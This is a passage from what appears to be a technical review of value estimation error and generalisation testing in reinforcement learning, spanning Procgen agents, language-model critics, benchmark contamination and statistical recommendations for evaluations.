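| PPG | Separate critic; actor's network also learns values | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | Separate critic; actor's network also learns advantages | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | DAAC without information about the order of observations | 163.7 | 129.9 |
| DCPG | One shared network with delayed critic updates | – | 184.5 |

DCPG uses a single network for the policy and the critic, so sharing one is not necessarily harmful. Moon and colleagues also tried a version in which a separate critic, trained without delay, supplied the advantages, and the delayed critic only trained the shared features. This version scored 174.4, which suggests that the delay improved the features and that the delayed critic was at least as useful as the undelayed one for judging actions.

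DAAC and IDAAC did much worse in this study than in the original. Moon and colleagues could reproduce the published scores only by tuning some settings separately for each game, and their own results use the same settings for every game. But Raileanu and Fergus write in their appendix that they also used the best settings overall. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, IDAAC's lead over PPG is doubtful.

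Moon and colleagues came closer than Raileanu and Fergus to measuring VEE. They collected 100 training episodes at intervals, recorded the critic's prediction at the start of each episode, and compared the average prediction with the average discounted return. DCPG's critic underestimated the true values early in training but reached them in most games by the end. DCPG therefore generalised well without lasting value error, at least on average and in opening states.

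The critics with a lower discount factor or a penalty kept underestimating the true values, and their agents generalised better than plain PPG. Moon and colleagues did not publish a comparison of predicted and true values for plain PPG, whose critic may have been just as inaccurate, so these results do not establish that better generalisation went with worse value prediction. If they computed the true values with the original discount factor, part of the error for the critic with the lower discount factor also comes from comparing values that were discounted differently.

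### Giving the critic more information

Unavoidable error doesn't affect a trained agent's choices, but it can disrupt learning. If the critic predicts 9.64 for both Ninja screens, a perfect run earns about 0.13 more than predicted on the short level and about 0.13 less on the long one. PPO would treat the moves in the first run as better than expected and those in the second as worse, although all were correct. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* shows that such errors cancel out in the average update but can still send individual updates in the wrong direction.

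The remedy in that study is to give the critic, but not the actor, the number of the current training level. This improved learning in a pole-balancing task with two strengths of gravity. It made no difference when both versions had the same gravity, as expected if the benefit comes from distinguishing levels whose values differ. In a simulated walking task, giving the actor the level number as well made returns collapse on both training and unseen terrain.

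The study also tested Procgen agents on 600 unseen levels per game. Two ways of giving the critic the level number raised returns by 21.2 and 40.8 per cent over an ordinary critic. In 11 of the 16 games, both also ended with a lower value loss, so better generalisation went with a better fit to values. Raileanu and Fergus found the reverse, but their critic had to work out the level from the images.

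However, the Procgen returns are low. In Maze they ranged from 1.2 to 1.5, well below the 5 that the blind agent scored on easy levels. Because the agents always took their most probable action, part of the gain could come from getting stuck less often.

### Why Amidar looked different

Amidar is deterministic and shows the whole board, so each screen has essentially one true value, and almost all of the agent's error was avoidable. In Procgen, the same view can appear in many levels with different values, so even an ideal critic would make errors.

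Unavoidable errors average out to 0 across all the levels that share a view, so they can't explain why the Amidar agent consistently overestimated value on altered boards.

The studies also compared different things. Witty and colleagues compared predictions with actual returns in changed situations, while Raileanu and Fergus compared the training losses of different agents. An overfitted Procgen agent might show the Amidar pattern if someone measured its VEE on unseen levels. In Ninja, Raileanu and Fergus's PPO agent averaged 7.3 points on training levels and 5.9 on unseen ones. If its critic were accurate on average in training and made equally high predictions for new levels, it would overestimate their returns by about 1.4 points (slightly less after discounting), which is ten times the unavoidable error in the example.

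By the same reasoning, an agent that generalises better could have a larger VEE even on unseen levels. IDAAC averaged 8.9 points on training levels of Ninja and 6.8 on unseen ones. If its critic also predicted its training average on unseen levels, it would overestimate by about 2.1 points, even though the agent earned more than PPO. Only experiments can show whether critics lower their predictions on unseen levels.

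### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured VEE on unseen Procgen levels, and no other published study appears to have either. Recent work still tends to report only reward. Chen and colleagues, for example, designed their 2026 method to stabilise value predictions, but they report only test return on unseen levels. Return improved substantially in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, while Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult.

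*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two critic designs for language models on datasets that differ increasingly from the training data. One design's squared error was modestly lower than the other's on familiar data and more than 50 per cent lower on a set of competition mathematics problems, so a comparison on training data alone would have missed most of the difference.

Moon and colleagues already ran 100 test episodes per agent on Procgen to measure reward, so finding the average signed VEE on unseen levels would only require recording the critic's prediction at the start of each episode. To estimate how much of the absolute error is unavoidable, an evaluator could freeze the policy and train a new critic on a very large number of fresh levels, with the same observations as the original critic. The new critic's remaining error on levels it was not trained on, measured against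 averages of many rollouts, would be an upper estimate of the unavoidable part.

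## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems or purchases on a website. The state is all the text so far, starting with the prompt, and each action adds one *token*, a word or part of a word. In most of these studies, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

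When the model receives a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, TAR is its probability of success, which an evaluator estimates by sampling several answers to each question. These studies usually leave the reward undiscounted, so the true value of a state is the probability of success from that state. If a critic predicts 0.7 for a question that the model solves four times in ten, its VEE is +0.3. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rewards of −1 and +1, so a value error of 0.2 is an error of 10 percentage points in the predicted probability of success.

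A half-written answer is also an easy state to restore, because an evaluator can feed the text back to the model and let it continue. Rollouts take longer in tasks with many turns. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters takes 3 to 6 seconds to reason and choose one move in a game. At that speed, 256 rollouts of 20 moves each, run one after another, would take between 4 and 9 hours for a single state. *ProAct* uses random moves instead, which allows over 1,000 rollouts of the puzzle game 2048 in under 3 seconds. These rollouts can help training, but they estimate the value of random play rather than the value of the model's own play.

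### Training without a critic

Many language models are trained without a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct (reward 1) and the rest are wrong (reward 0), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and every token of a wrong one gets about −0.6. The average is an estimate of the question's value, but GRPO calculates it from rewards already received instead of predicting it, so there is no VEE to measure. Training without a critic saves memory and compute, since a critic is often as large as the model itself. Shen and colleagues describe critic-free training as still widely used, citing the 2026 reports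 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6.

One substitute is to ask a language model for the probability of success. *Bringing Value Models Back* had GPT-5 estimate the chance that a smaller model would complete a partly written solution correctly. Even when the prompt included the smaller model's size and average success rate, GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a critic trained on actual outcomes (typical errors of about 0.36 and 0.23). The paper attributes this to GPT-5 having too little information about the particular model. A model might estimate its own chances better, but ordinary GRPO training doesn't correct its stated confidence against results, and the estimate may change with the wording of the prompt.

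Another substitute is a separately trained predictor. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, built one that takes a question and a record of which earlier questions a model got right or wrong, and predicts the model's success on the new question. It doesn't need retraining as the model changes. In the first pass through the training data, it ranked questions by the model's chance of success much better than an ordinary critic did. On one of the three models, its ranking over the whole of training was only slightly better than the critic's (0.904 against 0.898, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and the two were equally well calibrated.

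This predictor uses only the prompt, so it can't detect when an answer goes wrong partway through. Also, if it overestimates success on a new kind of question, that doesn't show that the language model's internal estimate is wrong, or that the language model has one. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) instead predicts value from the language model's internal states.

### A critic checked against 256 continuations

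When training uses a critic, the critic's errors can be large. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. They estimated the true value at each reasoning step by averaging the results of 256 continuations, and counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that average. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65 per cent. The critic often mistook hopeless states for good ones and vice versa.

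The reference values contain some noise. When the true chance of success is 0.5, an average of 256 continuations has a standard error of 0.03, so even a perfect critic would fail the test about once in ten tries. This noise is too small to explain the critic's errors.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did so only about as often as guessing would. They note that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so some of the five must have been nearly tied. But averaging just nine continuations was usually enough to identify the best step, so ties can't be the main reason for the critic's poor results. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can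 rely on memorisation there. If so, it resembles the Procgen critics that memorised backgrounds.

An ordinary training check, *explained variance*, did not reveal any of this. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of the returns. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a constant error has no variance, so a critic that is 0.3 too high in every state has the same explained variance as one without that bias. The measure would therefore miss the kind of uniform overestimation seen in Amidar.

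Replacing the critic with the averages of nine continuations raised test accuracy. Training this way also reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, although each round took longer.

### Critics since 2024

*Bringing Value Models Back* trained critics of the usual kind with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, and found similar errors at every size and wide variation between runs. Its alternative is a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. The usual critic picked the best of eight next steps 20.4 per cent of the time and the reasoning critic 33.2 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

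The table gives both critics' mean squared errors in the paper's test on increasingly unfamiliar questions.

| Test questions | Difference from training data | Usual critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | None | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 |

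The reasoning critic is better throughout, but neither critic's error rises steadily with distance from the training data. Both did better on unfamiliar science questions than on questions like those in training. The difficulty of the questions may explain part of this, at least for AIME. If a model fails nearly every question in a set, a critic that always predicts 0 is nearly right. Comparing each critic's error with that of the best constant guess for the same set would show whether the critic predicts well or the set is just easy to predict.

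Shen and colleagues trained critics for much larger models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters. They found that the critic's prediction for each question tracked the average result of independent rollouts for the 35-billion-parameter model. That comparison covers predictions made before the answer begins, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues found the largest errors late in the answer.

Their study also shows how a critic's estimates can become outdated during training. Only 5.0 per cent of answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct at the start, compared with 61.8 per cent after 1,600 updates. A critic that had learned the first rate would underestimate the later model's success on long answers by 57 percentage points. Shen and colleagues therefore pretrained the critic on answers from models of different strengths. This critic's early predictions were more accurate, although the amount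 of training data also differed.

The 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5 per cent over seven benchmarks with the critic and 76.4 with a modern version of GRPO. About 1.5 points of that lead appear to come from using the critic to select training questions, since it scored 79.0 without selection. The 397-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points over five benchmarks. Each update took 27 to 40 per cent longer with the critic. Shen and colleagues did not systematically test how much results vary between training runs.

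### What if a model trains on the test questions?

A higher benchmark score is weak evidence of generalisation if the benchmark's training and test questions are very similar. To test for this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one model on a benchmark's training questions and a second, which serves as a benchmark agent, on its test questions. Their measure, the Oracle Performance Gap, is the second model's test score minus the first's, divided by the second model's test score. The table gives success rates (%) for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO.

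| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler (contest mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53 |

The gap stayed at or below 1.1 per cent with another model family and on medical and logic questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that high scores on unseen questions no longer identify models that generalise well, since a model trained on those questions would score no higher. Similarly, testing an agent on new levels of CoinRun couldn't reveal that it was ignoring the coin.

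Another possible explanation for the result is that training on the test questions didn't teach the model much about them. It still failed 26 per cent of the MATH questions it had practised on. With five sampled answers per question and five passes through the data, it had about 25 attempts at each question, compared with about 26,000 per level for the CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels. The test-trained model is therefore not a true upper limit, and a method that learned more from each question might produce a gap.

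On MATH, a tenth of the training questions gave 92 per cent of the 7B model's gain. This suggests much of the training brought out something the model could already do, such as answering in a consistent format. On GSM8K, a tenth of the questions gave only 11 per cent of the gain, so this explanation doesn't fit every benchmark.

The HeadQA baseline needs checking. The paper reports the same scores, 54.96 for the 3B model and 52.24 for the 7B model, for untrained models in one table and for models fine-tuned on the test answers in another.

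Chen and colleagues argue that averages also hide differences between easy and hard questions. They trained each model on a single difficulty level. On the hardest training questions, the 7B model trained on that level scored 64 per cent and the one trained on the easiest level scored 52, while their averages over all levels differed by only 1.5 points. But the first model had seen those hard questions in training. In a separate experiment with unseen hard questions, the 7B scores were 52.5 and 50.0, a difference of probably one question, since scores move in steps of 2.5 points. The 3B scores on unseen questions differed more, at 47.5 and 32.5.

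### Five sets of 80 problems

Differences are more likely to appear when the test problems are further from the training data. Chen and colleagues used a text encoder to turn 44,785 problems into lists of numbers, so that problems with similar content had similar lists. They trained on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster. Then they sorted the rest by distance from those 2,000, divided them into five equal groups and drew 80 test problems from each. The table shows the change in success rate from before training to after, in percentage points.

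| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that training made the models worse on the farthest set. But that set has 80 problems, and after training the smaller model solved only three fewer and the larger model two fewer. If the trained and untrained models' results differ on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a loss this small could easily be due to chance.

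The steady decline is better evidence. Five unrelated numbers would fall in descending order only once in 120 times. Both models showed this order, although they answered the same problems, so the two results are not independent. Training therefore probably helps less as distance grows, but it has not been shown to cause harm. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on the farthest group, which would have shown how much improvement was possible there. Distance in such an encoding also reflects topic and wording, and two problems can be worded alike but need different methods.

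### Questions with a changed rule

The counterfactual test changes a rule of mathematics and states the new rule in the question. One question redefines how to count a number's divisors. Normally, one adds 1 to each exponent in the prime factorisation and multiplies the results, so 12, or 2² × 3, has 3 × 2 = 6 divisors. The new rule adds the results instead, which gives 5. The model factorised 12 correctly but answered 6.

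After training on MATH, the 7B model scored 74.8 per cent on ordinary questions and 41.2 per cent on altered ones. The 3B model fell from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent. Faulty questions explain only a little of the drop, since three reviewers judged about 95 per cent of a sample of 50 to be solvable. Some were still odd. One defined speed as time divided by distance, which gives hours per kilometre, but its expected answer was in kilometres per hour.

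Chen and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the models recite rules instead of reasoning. Their examples support this for some questions, but they report no counterfactual score for the models before training, so reinforcement learning may have caused the habit, left it unchanged or reduced it. The models are also small and date from 2024, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current systems.

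These models were trained with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have predicted their own failure. A predictor that assigned the 7B model the same success rate on altered questions as on ordinary ones would overestimate its success on the altered questions by 34 points.

### Agents that act over several turns

Questions with a single answer don't test much of what language-model agents do. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on two grid games, an online shopping task and mathematics. The games were Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes into place, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice. EVPO uses the critic when the critic's explained variance is above 0 and the group average otherwise. The table gives each method's best success rates (%) during training.

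| Task | Before training | GRPO | PPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 13.9 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 13.3 | 23.4 | 61.1 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 2.5 | 14.3 | 25.2 | 30.3 |
| Mathematics | 33.2 | 37.9 | 37.3 | 41.6 |

PPO clearly beat GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks but not on mathematics, where Shen and colleagues later found that methods with a critic did better. Differences in model size and critic training could explain the disagreement. The mathematics comparison is also imprecise, because each rate comes from 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the gap between PPO and GRPO is about three attempts out of 512.

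Pan and colleagues found that in Sokoban, the critic was less useful than a constant guess for about the first 150 updates. In FrozenLake, they added random noise to a fully trained critic's predictions, and the agent performed worse as the noise increased. This is direct evidence that value errors can harm an agent during training.

These scores measure success on the same kind of task as in training, and this can be true even when training covers many domains. For example, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* trains on 92,000 prompts from six domains, including code, logic and science, and tests on benchmarks from the same six.

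A test across environments would run the Sokoban agent in FrozenLake without further training. Pan and colleagues' results provide reference points for its score. If the agent succeeded in 25 per cent of games, it would be 11.7 points above the untrained model. PPO training in FrozenLake itself adds 47.8 points, so the agent would have achieved about a quarter of that gain. The same test could measure the critic's error. If the critic still predicted the 31 per cent success rate that PPO reached in Sokoban, its VEE would be +6 points. With the same prediction, its VEE would be +18 points if the agent did no better than the untrained model.

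## What the cases share, and how to design a comparable evaluation

Researchers have tested generalisation by changing many different things, and they have judged the results against many different references.

| Case | What varied | Main measure | Reference for attainable reward | Value error measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Start position, enemies, board, takeovers in mid-game | TAR and VEE | Benchmark agents, for the five interventions only | Yes |
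| Simulated robots | The agent in control before a takeover | Failure rate and mean return | The other agent's run from the same state | No, but published predictions allow a rough estimate |
| Simplified Atari games | Rules, opponents, appearance | Score relative to random play and a human expert | Human players, and benchmark agents in the 2024 study | No |
| Control tasks | Physical parameters such as motor power | Success rate | None in the summary scores | No |
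| Heating and cooling | Building, climate, goal, equipment | Penalty relative to a conventional controller | The controller, and specialist agents | No |
| CoinRun and Procgen | Generated levels | Success rate or return | Highest possible or practical return | Only on training levels, as an average |
| CoinRun with a moved coin | Position of the coin | How often the agent got the coin | Every coin was reachable | No, although the researchers examined the critic's predictions |
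| Language-model questions | Topic, difficulty, rules of mathematics | Success rate | A model trained on the test questions | No, because the models had no critic |
| Language-model critics | Question set, step within an answer | Error in the predicted chance of success | Not needed for this measure | Yes |

Only the Amidar study measured both reward and signed value error after changing the environment, so nearly all the evidence on how the two are related comes from one game. The reward results are also hard to compare. A 30 per cent fall could mean 30 per cent fewer successes in a control task, or an agent losing 30 per cent of its margin over random play in an Atari game. We can't tell how much of either fall was avoidable without a reference for the reward attainable in the changed environment.

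### Name the range of variation

No agent generalises to everything, so an evaluator should first name the factors that vary and the range of each. Kirk and colleagues point out that a method that improves generalisation in some settings may harm it in others.

Their example is a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. They call a test with both at 0.5 combinatorial interpolation, like the large, damp warehouse described earlier. They also define this category by the *convex hull* of the training settings, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them on a graph. Here that region is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. The test settings add up to only 1, so by this definition their own example would be extrapolation. Reporting the actual ranges avoids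 this ambiguity.

The description should include what the agent saw before its final training. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), notes that even an "unseen" cup may resemble cups in a large model's pretraining data. It recommends reporting which objects, scenes, instructions and robot bodies the training covered. Results from new episodes in the same kitchen, with the same objects and cameras, support claims about those conditions only.

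Everything outside the named range should stay fixed. For MiniHack, a suite of dungeon-game tasks, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends that all methods use the same actions, observations, episode length, reward function and game character.

### Keep the test set out of every choice

An evaluator needs separate sets of environments for training, validation and the final test. The validation set is for choosing settings and *checkpoints*, the copies of an agent saved during training. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that revise a policy over repeated attempts, allows 128 training episodes per environment. Its server then runs every valid checkpoint on 16 hidden validation cases, picks the one with the highest average return and scores it on 32 other hidden cases. It also runs random actions on those 32 cases, which gives a reference score at the same difficulty.

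If the claim is about extrapolation, the validation environments shouldn't come from the test range. For example, if a robot trains with torso densities of 750 to 1,250 and is tested on 1,250 to 1,500, picking the checkpoint that does best at 1,400 would use information about the test range, so the result would no longer be strictly zero-shot. The evaluator could instead train on densities of 750 to 1,150 and validate on 1,150 to 1,250, which is a smaller extrapolation.

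Tuning can determine which algorithm performs best in a comparison. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 114 recorded datasets and found that tuning often changed the ranking. Across 49 of these datasets, for example, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ after tuning. Different selections of datasets, each about as large as an established benchmark, also gave conflicting rankings. These experiments concern learning from recorded data, not changed environments, but in either setting a well-tuned new method has an unfair advantage over an untuned old one. Each method should get the same tuning budget on the validation set.

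The choice of checkpoint can matter as much. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, scores each training run by the average of its last five checkpoints. Scoring the best checkpoint instead would have raised the methods' average success rates by between 5.5 and 13.6 percentage points. Part of this difference reflects real decline late in training. On closing a dishwasher, for example, one method's runs peaked at 97.0 per cent on average and ended at 27.2 per cent. Luck also contributes to the difference. If an agent's true success rate stayed at 50 per cent, the best of 20 independent scores, each from 100 episodes, would average about 59 per cent.

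In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem on an Atari benchmark. Reporting the maximum score instead of the final score changed the results by more than the actual difference between the algorithms.

An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the scored checkpoints in advance, as *BiGym 2.0* does, or by choosing them on validation tasks, as *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) does for language-model agents that work in a computer terminal. With the second approach, a method that deteriorates late in training can still be scored at its earlier peak, so *Credit Where It Matters* judges stability separately, using the full training curves.

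For VEE, the prediction and the rollouts must come from the same checkpoint. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* warns that the commonly logged running average of recent training returns mixes results from several versions of the policy. If the agent was still improving, subtracting that average from the final critic's prediction would make an accurate critic look too optimistic. The study also advises checking the code to see whether the agent samples its actions, because software described as deterministic may still sample.

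### Change one thing, then several

Gao and colleagues describe a robot benchmark with 14 kinds of environmental change. Individual changes lowered five models' success by 30 to 50 per cent, and combined changes lowered it by at least 75 per cent. Testing changes both separately and together shows which ones matter and whether they interact.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of ordinary episodes, 72 per cent with a new camera angle and 63 per cent with a heavier object. The new angle reduces its success rate to 80 per cent of the original, and the heavier object reduces it to 70 per cent. If these effects multiplied, the robot would succeed in about 50 per cent of episodes with both changes (0.8 × 0.7 × 90). A result of 20 per cent would mean that the combination causes more failures than expected from the separate changes.

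Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations. An evaluator who can't test them all could test 17: the control, the five single changes, the ten pairs, and all five changes together.

An unchanged score can mean that the agent is ignoring something it should respond to. In another benchmark that Gao and colleagues describe, moving the camera cut one robot policy's success rate from 95.3 to 16.8 per cent, while changing the instructions had little effect. Further tests suggested that the models often ignored the instructions. An evaluation should therefore include some changes that require different behaviour. For example, an instruction could send the warehouse cart to another dock, so that a cart that ignored instructions would fail.

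### Add an unchanged control and a reference

The control should use the same software, number of episodes and scoring rules as the altered conditions. If the test runs in a rebuilt copy of a game, the control must run there too, because a small difference between simulators can make an agent fail. If the test has the agent take over from another agent, the control should have it resume one of its own runs at a similar point.

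Each altered condition also needs its own reference for attainable reward. With a benchmark agent and random play measured in that condition, the evaluator can calculate:

share of attainable reward = (agent's TAR − random play) / (benchmark's TAR − random play)

Suppose an agent's TAR falls from 100 to 35 after a change. Random play earns 10 in both versions, and the benchmark agent earns 110 in the original and 60 in the altered version. The agent's share falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Using the original benchmark for both would give 0.25 after the change, which would wrongly count the drop in attainable reward as part of the agent's failure. If the benchmark agent does no better than random play, the share is meaningless and only the raw scores are useful.

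The results should include the reference returns, because an agent's score depends on them. Omi and colleagues use a scale of this kind but define the expert as whatever policy produced the recorded data. If random play earns 10, an agent that earns 50 scores 1.0 against an expert that earns 50, but 0.4 against an expert that earns 110.

A benchmark agent can fail to learn, as one did in Amidar, so the evaluator should choose the best of several benchmark agents on validation environments and then score it on the test environments. Comparing the benchmark with human scores, a known solution or a replay of old moves can show that it is too low. It also helps to exclude impossible tests, as *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) does by testing navigation agents only on levels where a route to the goal exists.

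The agent's own critic is a poor substitute for a benchmark. Some training methods estimate how much reward an agent is missing on a level by subtracting the critic's predictions from the highest return the agent has earned there. Rutherford and colleagues checked this estimate on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. It should have been largest where the agent often failed, but was slightly larger on levels the agent already solved. They suspect inaccurate value predictions are the cause.

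### Rules for value estimation error

Published guidance on evaluation mostly concerns reward, so these rules follow from the problems in the individual experiments. A report of VEE should give:

- the discount factor, which must be the same for the predictions and the returns;
- the step at which rollouts stopped, and the most that later rewards could add;
- any clipping, rescaling or bonus in the rewards that the critic learned to predict;
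- how the evaluator chose the states, how many there were, and how many rollouts started from each;
- the average prediction and average true value in each condition, including the control;
- the signed and absolute errors, in raw units before any normalisation.

A reader can tell from the raw averages whether VEE rose because the prediction went up or the true value went down. Dividing each condition's error by its own reward, as in the Amidar study, hides this.

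An evaluator can correct squared errors for the noise in the rollouts. If σ² is the variance of the returns from a state and n is the number of rollouts, then on average:

squared difference between prediction and rollout average = VEE² + σ²/n

In the warehouse with the blocked aisle, σ is 4.05, so a perfect critic would appear to have a squared error of 16.4 with one rollout per state and 1.6 with ten. With two or more rollouts per state, the evaluator can estimate σ² from their spread and subtract σ²/n from the squared error. Absolute errors have no such simple correction.

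### Rules for accumulated reward

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) treats a discount factor added to make training easier as an internal setting of the agent. If the task itself has no discounting, the paper recommends judging performance by the undiscounted return, which is TAR. The evaluator should report the raw average and the normalised score for each condition, because an average over conditions can hide one in which the agent always fails.

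The time limit also needs reporting. In Mountain Car, Patterson and colleagues compared limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps and found that shorter limits made an algorithm look better and less variable. Each step gives a reward of −1, so an agent that never gets up the hill has a TAR of −200 with the shortest limit and −10,000 with the longest.

An evaluation should report a failure rate alongside TAR, since a good average can hide falls late in an episode. Gao and colleagues advise stating the definition of success, the time limit and the treatment of retries and human help. A 90 per cent success rate with retries is not the same as 90 per cent at the first attempt. They also show that a robot with no failures in 20 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 13.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 50 trials without a failure, the limit is 5.8 per cent. To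 have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between policies with success rates of 60 and 70 per cent, an evaluation needs about 356 trials of each.

A failure rate over all levels may still hide a small group on which an agent nearly always fails. Rutherford and colleagues measure this with a *worst-case average*, which statisticians call conditional value at risk:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
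2. Run the agent for 10 episodes on each.
3. Select the levels with the lowest success rates, such as the worst 1 per cent.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report the new average.

The second set of runs matters because some levels were selected only because the agent was unlucky on them. If the agent's true success rate were 80 per cent on every level, its worst 100 levels would average about 43 per cent in the first runs by chance, and about 80 per cent in the second. When levels do differ in difficulty, the new average may somewhat overstate the agent's success rate on the hardest 100 levels, because some of those levels were left out in favour of easier ones on which the agent was unlucky.

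In single-robot navigation, the training methods that Rutherford and colleagues compared had similar average success over all levels, but their own method did better on the worst levels. Each agent has its own worst levels, so this comparison measures how badly each agent can do, not which agent is better on a fixed set of hard levels.

The same procedure can test value predictions on the worst levels if the returns come from the second runs. In the example with equal levels, a critic that correctly predicted 0.8 everywhere would seem to overestimate by 0.37 if the evaluator used the first runs.

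### More episodes or more training runs?

Scores vary between agents trained from different random seeds, between levels and between episodes on the same level. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 across seeds, 4 across levels and 5 across episodes. If each of S agents plays the same L levels for E episodes each, and no agent is unusually good or bad at particular levels, the standard error of the average score is:

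standard error = √(2²/S + 4²/L + 5²/(S × L × E))

| Training seeds | Levels | Episodes per level for each agent | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 400 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.92 |

Running ten times as many episodes hardly reduces the standard error, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five agents. Doubling the number of agents reduces it by about a quarter. Treating the first design's 500 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.30, less than a third of the correct figure.

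Variation between training seeds doesn't matter if the claim is about one finished agent rather than the method that produced it. *Credit Where It Matters* repeats its whole evaluation three times for each selected checkpoint and states that the resulting spread doesn't include variation between training runs.

Comparing conditions can be much more precise than estimating an average score. If the same five agents play 100 matching levels with and without a change, the differences between agents and between levels cancel, and the standard error of the drop in score would be 0.32 in this example. Real agents differ in how much a change affects them, so the actual error would be larger. The evaluator can estimate it from the spread of the agents' individual drops.

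### Averages, intervals and failed runs

To combine scores from many tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks and averages the middle half. If eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 9, the ordinary mean is about 1.8, mostly because of the 9, while the interquartile mean is 0.9.

To estimate the uncertainty, they recommend a *stratified bootstrap*. For each task, a program randomly draws as many runs as the experiment had for that task, allowing repeats. It then recalculates the overall score from all the drawn runs. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the scores. In a check on 26 Atari games, these intervals were reliable with 10 runs per game but too narrow with 3.

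If a generalisation test runs each agent in ten altered conditions, one bad training run may lower all ten of that agent's scores. The program should then resample whole agents, each with all its results, instead of resampling separately within each condition. Gao and colleagues likewise recommend resampling whole tasks, runs or sites when trials are related.

The interquartile mean is less suitable as the only summary because it ignores the worst quarter of the scores. In the example with eight runs, the two lowest could have scored anything up to 0.5 without changing the result. Patterson and colleagues report that about 5 per cent of DQN training runs failed badly on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task. A sample of ten runs has a 60 per cent chance of including no such failure, and several standard confidence intervals from such a sample missed the true average. About 20 runs gave accurate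 bootstrap intervals, and 30 were enough to estimate the average well.

Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean most useful across many environments, some trivial and others nearly impossible. *Position* (2024) favours the ordinary mean, partly because it includes the lowest scores. The choice of summary statistic can change a ranking. In *SUN* (2026), a study of exploration methods, one method came second by the interquartile mean but fifth by the median, because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes.

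Averaging within a game can also hide complete failure on one version of it. In the 2025 study of simplified Atari games, Blüml and colleagues averaged results across the altered versions of each game before combining the games. This has the advantage of stopping a game with many versions from counting too much.

In studies of generalisation, the failed runs are often of most interest. A sensible report includes the interquartile mean with its confidence interval, the ordinary mean, the failure rate and the score of every training run. It can also include a *tolerance interval*, which is the range expected to contain, for example, 90 per cent of the agents that the method produces. Unlike a confidence interval, its width doesn't shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows.

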